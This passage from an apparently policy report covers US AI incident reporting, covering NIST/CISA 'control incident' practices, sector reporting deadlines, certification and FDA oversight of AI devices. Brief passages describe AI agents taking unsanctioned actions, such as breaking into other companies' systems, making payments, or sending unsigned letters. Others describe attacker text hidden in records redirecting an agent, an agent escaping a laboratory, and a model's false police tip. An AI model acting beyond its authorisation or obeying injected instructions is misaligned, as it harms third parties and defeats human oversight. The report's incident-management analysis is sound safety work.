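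A cybersecurity incident targets an information system or its data, while a control incident originates with the AI system. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. A control incident can also happen outside computer security, such as when an agent moves physical equipment or makes a payment without permission.

Suppose the letter-drafting tool becomes an agent that can also send messages, and the hospital forbids it to send letters a doctor hasn't signed. If it sends an unsigned letter, that could be a control incident. If it tries to send one but the mail system blocks it, that could be a near-miss. If an attacker's hidden text makes it send the letter, NIST, NSA and CISA would treat the action as instructed, and the hospital would probably have a cybersecurity incident. If the tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a letter,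 neither definition fits, although this is the failure most likely to hurt a patient.

Under the reporting practices, an organisation tells everyone whose systems the agent compromised and meets its legal duties, including any duty to report to CISA. It can then voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with the federal institute and the NSA. The National Law Review adds that these reports should focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them. Finally, the organisation should inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

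Recent notifications have been slow. An executive of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* the executive writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that a false tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The executive, whose company sells security services, argues that the practices are written for laboratories and not for victims. This criticism is only partly fair, because the practices do ask laboratories to notify victims, though they set no deadline or penalty.

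### Evidence after a failure

The October practices followed a workshop on May 14, 2026, which grew out of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and drew more than 400 participants. Raunak and Cihon's slides for the event, *AI Incident Management* (2026), quote the plan's aim of limiting the damage to critical services and infrastructure when AI systems fail. NIST published the findings on November 2 as Internal Report 8621, which it announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

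Participants said that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss hidden instructions, changes in a model's behaviour or an agent's unauthorised actions. ExecutiveGov reports that investigators may also fail to reproduce an incident because an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions. If the tool omits a certain patient's allergy from one draft in 20, an investigator who runs the same record five more times has only a 23% chance of seeing the fault again, and would need 59 runs for a 95% chance. These runs are possible only if the supplier still has the version that drafted the letter. The hospital therefore needs to keep the record as the tool received it, the draft, the signed letter and the version number.

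Records of prompts and outputs help investigators, but they also contain sensitive data that hospitals have to protect. Workshop participants saw this tension, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A hospital could keep full records for a limited time and restrict who can open them, but it would have to keep them long enough to discover harm that develops slowly.

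The hospital often doesn't hold the evidence. The model's developer, a reseller or a cloud company may control the technical records and the means of repair. Participants wanted contracts to cover audit rights, notice of incidents and the preservation of evidence. For the letter-drafting tool, the hospital group could also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model and to warn it when another customer finds a serious fault. A large hospital group can probably negotiate such terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

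NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, SP 800-61. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The forgotten allergy would belong in the second part. MeriTalk found no deadlines in the plan.

### Who must be told, and by when

Congress has not created a general duty to report AI failures, so reporting duties vary by industry. The device deadlines below come from the FDA's medical device reporting regulation, and the bank deadlines from a rule federal banking supervisors adopted in 2021. The power deadlines come from the grid's reliability standard on cyber incidents, CIP-008, and the Department of Energy's emergency reporting form, DOE-417.

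| Setting | Event | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device | A death that the device may have caused or contributed to | Hospital tells the FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
| Medical device | A serious injury of the same kind | Hospital tells the maker | 10 working days |
| Medical device | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | Maker tells the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if it must act to prevent a risk of substantial harm |
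| Bank | A computer incident that seriously disrupts its business or is likely to | Bank tells its federal supervisor | 36 hours |
| Bank | A serious disruption of four hours or more at a service provider | Provider tells the bank | As soon as possible |
| Power utility | A cyber incident that compromises or disrupts protected grid systems | Utility tells the industry's information-sharing centre and CISA | 1 hour |
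| Power utility | Uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts or more of customer demand for at least 15 minutes | Utility tells the Department of Energy | 1 hour |

The deadlines suit the speed at which each kind of harm spreads. A blackout, for example, can cross a region in minutes. But they all depend on someone noticing an event. A slow rise in a model's error rate has no obvious starting point, so it may never trigger a deadline.

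None of these duties depends on whether AI was the cause. If an AI device misses a stroke and the patient dies, the hospital and the maker may both have to report it, but as a device problem. A lending model that turns down good borrowers would probably not trigger the 36-hour rule, because the bank's computers are working normally. A utility does not have to report a badly wrong demand forecast to the Department of Energy if its operators correct the error before customers lose power. If the letter-drafting tool is not legally a medical device, the FDA's rule does not cover its omissions, even fatal ones.

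CISA is preparing a broader reporting duty under a 2022 law. Critical infrastructure companies covered by its rule would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* says that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report to CISA, though the grid standard separately requires utilities to notify the agency. The new rule would cover cyber incidents, so it would not require companies to report a model that is merely wrong.

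### Whether field failures reach the test bench

None of the reporting rules for devices, banks and power utilities names the federal institute as a recipient. Its staff can read the device reports that the FDA publishes, but banks' notices to their supervisors are confidential. Only the voluntary reporting route in the October practices names the institute, and it covers agents that exceed their instructions. Most of those reports will presumably come from AI developers. The institute may therefore learn about an agent that escaped from a laboratory but not about failures in deployed systems, such as allergies missing from patient records.

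NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes formal reports to a government authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Such an exchange would be enough to improve tests, and it need not expose a hospital to punishment. NIST plans to study information sharing and set up a community of interest on incidents. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would go further by creating a five-member board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks.

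If the hospital group discovers that its tool often misses allergies recorded on scanned pages, the institute could add scanned pages to a test of long medical records and run it on the models behind other suppliers' tools. The next hospital could then learn of the weakness before buying. The institute would need the model version, the kind of document and error, and the number of letters checked, but no patient's name. The number of letters matters because 40 missed allergies would be alarming in 500 letters but much less so in 50,000.

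## How voluntary measurement enters a regulator's decision

Hospitals, banks and their regulators are free to ignore almost everything NIST has published about testing and monitoring AI. NIST cannot compel companies in other fields either, yet some of them lose sales and pay penalties because of documents it wrote. Voluntary technical work can gain force in five main ways: a regulator writes a standard into its rules, a certifier relies on laboratories that NIST has checked, buyers consult a public comparison, a government customer puts a requirement into its contracts, or a court or supervisor treats a framework as the measure of reasonable care.

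### Standards in regulations

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards written only for government, unless that would conflict with the law or be impractical. The White House Office of Management and Budget explains this duty in its *Revised Circular A-119* (2016). A standard qualifies as a voluntary consensus standard under the circular only if it comes from a body that is open to interested parties, lets no single interest dominate, follows due process, hears appeals and works by general agreement.

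Agencies can turn down a standard that would not meet their needs, but if they use a government standard instead, they must send OMB their reasons. A standard binds companies only when an agency writes it into a regulation, often just by citing it.

Nuclear power is an old example. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a code for boilers and pressure vessels, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules require reactor owners to follow particular editions of it. Where the commission disagrees with the code, it adds its own conditions. The FDA is less strict with medical devices, and lets makers choose whether to rely on the standards it recognises.

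NIST's own AI documents don't fit this route well. NIST wrote its draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, itself and asked for comments, rather than having a balanced committee agree on it. The 1995 Act therefore gives a bank supervisor no reason to prefer the guidance. That would change if a standards body adopted the method, and the institute's mandate includes helping industry write voluntary standards.

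OMB's circular also suggests which AI standards regulators could adopt most easily. Standards for methods of measurement ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that involve less objective judgements, so a standard for counting missing medicines in discharge letters would be easier to adopt than one for how many are acceptable. OMB also wants agencies to prefer standards that set a result over those that prescribe how to achieve it. Agencies would therefore favour a rule that no more than 0.5% of signed letters lack a key fact over a rule that two doctors read every letter, which might not achieve much if both read in a hurry.

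The main drawback is that the cited standard can become outdated, because a regulation that cites one edition stays with that edition until the agency amends it. Many commenters on OMB's circular favoured a review every three to five years, and a test method for language models could go out of date several times in that period.

### From laboratory to certificate

When a requirement calls for testing, NIST often leaves the tests to private laboratories and assesses their staff, equipment and methods through its accreditation programme. Another body then decides whether a product passes, based on a laboratory's evidence.

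Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, NIST recommends laboratories to the Election Assistance Commission, which accredits them and certifies voting machines that pass their tests. Federal law leaves states free to buy uncertified machines, but most states require some part of the process.

Encryption shows more clearly how long this can take. The federal standard FIPS 140 sets security requirements for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data and creates keys. Federal agencies that need encryption must use modules that NIST and its Canadian partner agency have validated. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page, data encrypted with any other module counts as "unprotected plaintext".

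The cryptographic module that the company Geomys built for Go, a programming language from Google, has an unusually well documented history. *The FIPS 140-3 Go Cryptographic Module* (Valsorda, McCarney and Shoemaker, 2025) reports that a laboratory called Lightship Security tested the module on 23 combinations of operating system and processor. Geomys submitted a frozen copy, so it was clear exactly which code the result would cover.

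| Date | What happened to the module |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Go 1.24 comes out with version 1.0.0 of the module |
| May 2025 | The module joins NIST's list of modules in process and waits 200 days |
| October 2025 | Geomys amends it to satisfy clarified rules on how it checks its own keys |
| December 2025 | NIST's review begins and takes about 116 days |
| February 2026 | Go 1.26 comes out with the next version of the module |
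| April 2026 | The laboratory and the reviewers settle their comments, and NIST issues the certificate on April 27 |

The waiting times come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an automated record of NIST's list. Go's module spent about eleven months on the list, more than half of that time before the review began. The next version joined the list five days before the first one got its certificate, and reviewers were still discussing it with the laboratory in early November. While that review continued, anyone who wanted a certified version of the module had to use the one from February 2025.

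NIST's *Certificate #5247* is valid until April 2031. It applies only when the module operates in its approved mode and gives no assurance about the minimum strength of the keys. Reports on AI models would be more useful to regulators if they listed their exclusions as plainly.

The queue used to be much worse. In a presentation for Lightship, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and seven certificates issued in August and September. An estimated 15 people were available to do the work. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years, longer than a certificate remains valid.

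NIST had tried a shortcut in 2024, issuing two-year interim certificates after a less rigorous review. In *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, another laboratory, atsec, described the queue as much improved afterwards, but Lawlor thought the shortcut had made little difference to waiting times. In October 2025 the programme announced lighter reviews for some simpler modules. By November 26, 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) was down to 181 modules. Only 13 of the 173 named modules were waiting for a review to start, nine of them for less than a month. Most of the delay now seems to come from the reviews and the comments that follow.

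NIST is also trying to automate the process. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that reviews have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the speed of software releases.

A certificate can even hinder a repair. When someone discovers a flaw in a certified module, its maker may fix the flaw within days, but the fixed version has no certificate. FedRAMP (2025), the programme that reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies, generally prefers the fixed version to a certified one with a known flaw. It expects providers that use uncertified fixes to show that major new versions go to NIST for validation within six months. A regulator that certified the letter-drafting tool would need a similar policy, or hospitals might have to keep using a version that they knew left out allergies.

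### Public comparisons

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000 and has accepted submissions continuously since 2017. Developers submit a program, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers cannot see, such as visa and police pictures, and publishes the error rates under their names. No federal law requires a product to reach a certain score, but the results matter because buyers look at them. US Customs and Border Protection, for example, has cited them when defending the software it uses to match travellers' faces.

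The tests have also uncovered problems that buyers could hardly have found on their own. In December 2019, NIST reported that many of the 189 algorithms it tested wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. The differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms, so a police force had good reason to check which one it was buying.

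A month later, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. Software had matched his driving licence photo to a blurry picture from a shop's security camera. The software used algorithms from two companies whose products NIST had tested, but a ranking could not make the picture sharper or stop officers from treating a possible match as proof. NIST had not tested the police workflow, which changed when the city settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and the police agreed not to arrest people based on a face match alone.

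NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation has much the same design. Even if it expands to cover medical records, a hospital will still have to test how its doctors use the drafts.

### Government contracts

The federal government can also set requirements as a customer. The institute's agreement to support the USAi platform could lead to such requirements, because its partner, the General Services Administration (GSA), buys goods and services for other agencies. The two signed a memorandum that covers evaluation within users' real workflows, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* adds that the institute will choose and interpret the benchmarks.

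The memorandum puts no duty on suppliers. That would take a contract clause. For example, NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists security requirements for sensitive government information on contractors' computers. It binds no company on its own, but Defense Department contracts required suppliers to meet it by the end of 2017.

In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 against these requirements, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. The following year, a consultant hired by the company told it that the true score was −142. MORSECORP took almost another year to correct the figure, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had made false claims to the government.

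This power applies only to companies that sell to the government, so it would affect private hospitals indirectly, if at all. But the Department of Veterans Affairs runs the country's largest hospital system. If it required a study of the medicines a drafting tool omits before buying the tool, the supplier could also give the results to its other customers, though their wards might differ from the department's.

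### Reasonable care

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, after an order from President Obama, and issued version 2.0 in 2024. The framework lists results an organisation should aim for, such as knowing what software it runs and being able to restore its data after an attack. It is voluntary for private companies, but lawmakers have given some of them reasons to use it.

A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to the framework or to one of several alternatives. Since January 2021, federal law has required the Department of Health and Human Services to consider recognised security practices, including NIST's, when it penalises hospitals for breaches of health data rules. A hospital has to show that it had the practices in place for the previous 12 months.

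The department's rules on lost data also rely on NIST's work. A hospital that loses patient records does not have to notify the patients if it had encrypted the records by methods consistent with NIST's publications and kept the key safe.

Texas has extended this approach to AI. Under a law in force since January 2026, a company can have a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

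Insurers tend to ask about specific safeguards. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had wrongly said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. An insurer could similarly ask a hospital how often it checks its AI-drafted letters and refuse to pay if the answer was false.

A company can follow common practice and still be held liable. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A hospital could likewise follow every NIST document on AI and still lose a case if it had ignored a cheap way to catch missing allergies.

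### Profiles and the draft Cyber AI Profile

Version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Few organisations can work on all of them at once. They can use a profile to select outcomes, rank them or explain what they mean for a particular purpose. A hospital might write one profile of its current security and another of the security it wants, then plan how to get from the first to the second. NIST also publishes community profiles for groups of organisations with a common concern, and it plans one for AI in critical infrastructure.

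In December 2025, NIST released *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a community profile drafted by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues. Usually called the Cyber AI Profile, it covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend computers, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework, it adds considerations specific to AI and suggests a priority. According to Goodwin Procter's summary, it recommends making sure the relevant teams know which business results depend on AI and can respond when it makes errors. In the hospital, that would mean knowing which wards use the drafting tool and who takes over the letters if it fails.

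The profile is still unfinished. NIST collected comments until January 30, 2026 and held a workshop that month. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a spring working session, reports more than 1,400 comments. NIST had planned to follow the preliminary version with a full public draft in 2026.

The profile contains recommendations and priorities instead of a required result, so even when it is complete, a hospital will not be able to pass or fail it as a module passes or fails FIPS 140. It is also mainly about security, so it could help with premise 2 of the hospital's case, on text hidden in records, but would help less with a tool that leaves out allergies when nobody is attacking it.

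In August 2026, NIST released a draft guide to using AI to prepare an organisation's security profiles. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*, the guide warns that its examples are not assurance methods and that qualified people should review the output. Without that review, a hospital that used a chatbot to write its profile would have little idea whether it was accurate.

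### Conditions that AI often lacks

FIPS 140 works as well as it does because the product stays the same, the requirement is fixed, and anyone with the right equipment can repeat the test. The discharge-letter tool meets all three conditions poorly.

| Condition | Encryption module | Face recognition program | Discharge-letter tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | The maker submits a frozen copy | The developer submits a frozen copy | The supplier may replace the model at any time unless the contract forbids it |
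| Fixed requirement | The standard defines the correct output | Two pictures show the same person or they do not | Key facts depend on the patient, and physicians may disagree about them |
| Repeatable test | The same inputs give the same output, and software can generate new cases | The same pictures give the same result, but new ones need reliable labels | Drafts can vary between runs, and a physician has to judge each new case |

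Face recognition also relies on machine learning, so the difficulty comes from the task and the way suppliers deliver the product, not from AI as such. A hospital could reduce the difficulty by insisting on a fixed version and testing only for medicines on the pharmacy's list, which software can check. Certifying that would be feasible, but the certificate would cover only a small part of what makes a letter safe.

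Speed is a harder problem. A process as slow as the one for Go's module would take eleven months to evaluate the best model in the world, longer than DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag behind the leading American models. Hospitals might accept an older model in exchange for better evidence, as they do with much of their equipment, but attackers would have the newer models.

Regulators could instead certify things that change more slowly, such as a supplier's procedure for testing each update or its ability to restore an earlier version. Such a certificate would show that the supplier's procedure is sound, but a hospital would still need evidence that the latest update works on its own patients.

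### Rules without rulemaking

One objection to these routes is that they let NIST make rules by accident. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before they bind anyone. A technical document can become compulsory in practice without these steps if everyone with power starts to treat it that way. Lawyers were preparing for this within weeks of the first draft of the Cyber AI Profile. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warned that the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. This was a prediction about a draft, but companies can make it come true by acting on such warnings.

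The objection is weakest where a regulation cites a fixed edition of a standard, because the public can comment on the proposed regulation, and stronger where a rule or contract refers to whatever version is current. The Defense Department's clause on NIST Publication 800-171 referred to the current version. When NIST was about to issue a new revision in May 2024, the department had to tell its contracting officers to keep using the old one, or new contracts would have imposed requirements the department was not ready for. The Texas law also refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI. If the White House told NIST to rewrite that profile, as it told NIST to revise the parent framework in 2025, a legal defence in Texas could change without a vote by the state's legislature.

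FIPS 140 has a similar weakness. Geomys complains in its *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) that the current standard mostly points to an international standard that readers have to buy. NIST replaces parts of that standard with its own publications, and one of these now points to a web page of approved ways to create keys. NIST can therefore change what a compulsory standard allows by editing that page. This helps it keep up with technology, but a company that checks only the published standard could miss the change.

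A regulator can avoid most of this by citing a dated version, ensuring it is free to read, and inviting comments before adopting the next one. But the regulator will then often be enforcing a version that experts have already improved.

### Evidence of use and effect

Figures on the Cybersecurity Framework don't settle the opposite objection, that voluntary documents change nothing. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of American organisations used the framework in 2015 and expected half to do so by 2020, but "using" it can mean anything from rebuilding a security programme to mentioning the framework in a policy. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most of the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had no method for determining how widely their sectors had adopted it, and that none had measured the resulting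 improvements across a sector.

In NIST's tests of face recognition, the best software failed to find a matching picture in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. NIST attributed the gain to a new kind of neural network. Developers would probably have adopted it without the tests, but the tests let buyers see which developers had made the change.

Compulsory standards change products, though not always for the better. Valsorda and colleagues consider the operating system the best source of the random numbers that encryption needs, but FIPS 140 in practice requires a separate generator inside the module. They built one and fed it random data from the operating system, which the standard permits but does not credit. They say the result is as strong as their preferred design, but it is slower. They also write that complying with FIPS 140 "doesn't necessarily improve security".

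The MORSECORP case shows that a report of adoption can mean little. For three years after the industry's deadline, contractors could claim nearly perfect scores and few people checked. MORSECORP's real score turned out to be 246 points lower than the one it claimed. If a regulator asked hospitals whether they follow NIST's advice on AI, some would probably overstate how closely they do. The regulator would learn more by asking how many letters they checked last month and how many of those had a medicine missing.

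## Health: AI in medical devices and clinical software

Unlike NIST, the FDA can keep an AI product off the market until its maker supplies the evidence the law requires. But this power applies only to medical devices. Much hospital software, probably including the letter-drafting tool, is not legally a medical device.

### How the FDA reviews AI

Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges this intended use mainly from the maker's label, advertising and other claims. The same model could therefore run both a program that checks brain scans for strokes, which is a device, and one that books the scans, which is not.

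The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the review route. Most class I devices, such as tongue depressors, go on sale without review. Class II covers moderate risks and includes most software that reads scans. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm.

| Route | Typical case | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Class II, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
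| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | The device is reasonably safe and effective under controls that later devices of its type must also meet |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective |

Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) counted 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, of which 877 had come through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval. A maker can often show equivalence with stored scans, without testing the software on new patients.

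The list had grown to 1,614 devices by its September 4, 2026 update, and about three quarters of them were for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) notes that none used generative AI, which produces new text or images.

### Software that escapes review

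In 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a device, including some that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued on January 6, explains how the agency reads that exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) goes through the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or sensor.
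- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports the decisions of a health professional, not of a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that the older text added conditions not in the law. One such condition was that software should offer a clinician several options. The FDA now generally won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

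The agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size. A day later it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software (Sheppard Mullin, *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, 2026), so makers had less advice on evidence as well as more freedom.

The fourth criterion is the weak point. It depends on whether a clinician could check the advice, but wrong suggestions often misled even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

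The letter-drafting tool summarises records for a doctor who signs the letter, so it probably falls outside FDA review. The hospital group's own assurance case would then be the main check on it. If the supplier added a feature that read the patient's X-rays and put a diagnosis in the letter, the FDA would probably regulate that feature.

### Approving changes in advance

A maker normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This suits a hip implant better than a model that its maker retrains every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without coming back. The FDA's guidance on AI devices gives a plan three parts:

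- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed pass marks and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and the software is cleared for use with machines from two manufacturers. Its plan lists one change, adding a third manufacturer. The protocol requires a test on 1,000 radiologist-labelled X-rays from the new machines, taken at three hospitals that supplied no training data. The updated software has to find at least 90% of the collapsed lungs, correctly identify at least 90% of the X-rays without one, and do no worse than before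 on machines from the original two manufacturers. If it passes, the company changes the label, tells its customers and releases the update; otherwise, the old version stays in use. The plan doesn't cover children, so using the software on them would need a new review.

If 100 of 1,000 test X-rays show a collapsed lung and the software finds 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 83% to 94%. A stricter plan would require the bottom of that interval to be above the pass mark, and the company would need more X-rays to meet it.

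The law also limits how far small changes can add up. A competitor seeking 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with this software must use the version the FDA originally cleared, not one updated under the plan.

A plan works best when the maker controls the model. If the product runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company decides what changes and when, so the maker can hardly describe the changes in advance. The maker could buy the right to keep a fixed version, as the hospital group could for its letters.

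### The evidence behind authorised devices

Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, 505 had a clinical performance study in their public FDA documents. Another 218 were explicitly reported to have none, and the documents were unclear for the remaining 180. Among the 505 devices with a study, 193 had a retrospective one, which uses existing records, and 53 had a prospective one, which collects data from patients after the study begins. Of the 53 prospective studies, 12 were randomised trials and 41 were not randomised. The design was not reported for the other 259 devices with a study. So only about 6% of the 903 devices had a study that the public could identify as prospective.

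Fewer than a third of the 505 had results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age. The 2025 analysis does not give the overall share tested at several hospitals, but a 2021 study by Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford found no publicly reported multi-site evaluation for 93 of 130 AI devices.

The FDA also sees confidential material, so a test's absence from the public summary doesn't prove that nobody did it. But a hospital choosing between products has only the summary and whatever the salesperson provides.

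There is even less evidence that patients do better with these devices. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices on the market by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of the trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The search relied mainly on links in the FDA's summaries, so it probably missed some trials. Even if it missed nine out of ten, most devices would still have no such trial.

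Two studies have examined whether devices with limited evidence fail more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recall events affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty.

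Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker result in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices that explicitly had no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But recalls were far more common for devices that combine software with hardware than for software alone (12.1% against 2.1%). After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one, with margins of error much wider than the gap between the two estimates.

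Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, since someone has to notice the fault first. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Their devices may also have more users to report problems. The case for better testing before sale is still strong, but more because of the missing studies than the recall figures.

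### Why a result may not carry over to another clinic

Even a good study can mislead a hospital whose patients differ from the study's. Two common measures of a diagnostic device are sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. If both are 90%, the device would give very different results for 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic, where 10% have the disease, than for 1,000 in a screening programme, where 1% do.

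| | Specialist clinic (10% sick) | Screening programme (1% sick) |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 10 |
| Sick patients flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 50% | 8% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. With sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence p (the share of patients who have the disease), it equals sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)). In the screening programme, 11 of every 12 flags would be false alarms, although the device has the same sensitivity and specificity as in the clinic. To bring the predictive value back to 50%, the maker would have to raise the specificity to about 99.1%.

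A hospital can do this calculation with its own prevalence before it buys a device, but it needs the device's sensitivity and specificity. Windecker and colleagues found sensitivity figures for only 183 of the 505 devices that had a clinical study.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change with different scanners, milder cases or different record-keeping. The Epic Sepsis Model was designed to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals got it with their record software, without FDA review. When University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own patients in 2021, the results were much worse than Epic's own figures. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients (also cited in Abulibdeh et al.). About 7% of the patients had sepsis, so for every 1,000 patients the model caught about 23 of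 70 cases and raised 180 alerts, of which only about one in eight was right.

### Generative AI

A chatbot for patients can receive any question and answer it in many ways, so its intended use is harder to define and its error rate is harder to measure than for a program that flags collapsed lungs, which has one output to check.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI in medical devices in November 2024 and its use in mental health a year later. At the second meeting, experts wanted the agency to distinguish products sold directly to consumers from those a clinician prescribes and oversees, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI*. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which metrics to track and what should trigger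 a new assessment.

A discussion paper followed on August 18, 2026. It proposes rating a generative device's risk on two scales: how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the first scale runs from a health risk score that only informs someone to a system that prescribes medicine by itself. The FDA is also considering whether to test chatbots over whole conversations, since a chat can start with general information and end with advice to act.

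The agency compares its possible approach to testing with the training of physicians. In the press release that accompanied the paper (FDA, 2026), it describes a two-step "competency assessment". The maker would first run the device on benchmarks, then confirm in a clinical setting that it performs as intended. NIST's guidance on benchmarks could help with the first step. The second step resembles the local studies that the hospital group needed for its letters.

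One idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful products to patients sooner, but monitoring is slow. The hospital group's reviewers needed 14 weeks to detect a rise in omissions. A delay like that would matter far more if the software were giving wrong doses than if its wording were clumsy.

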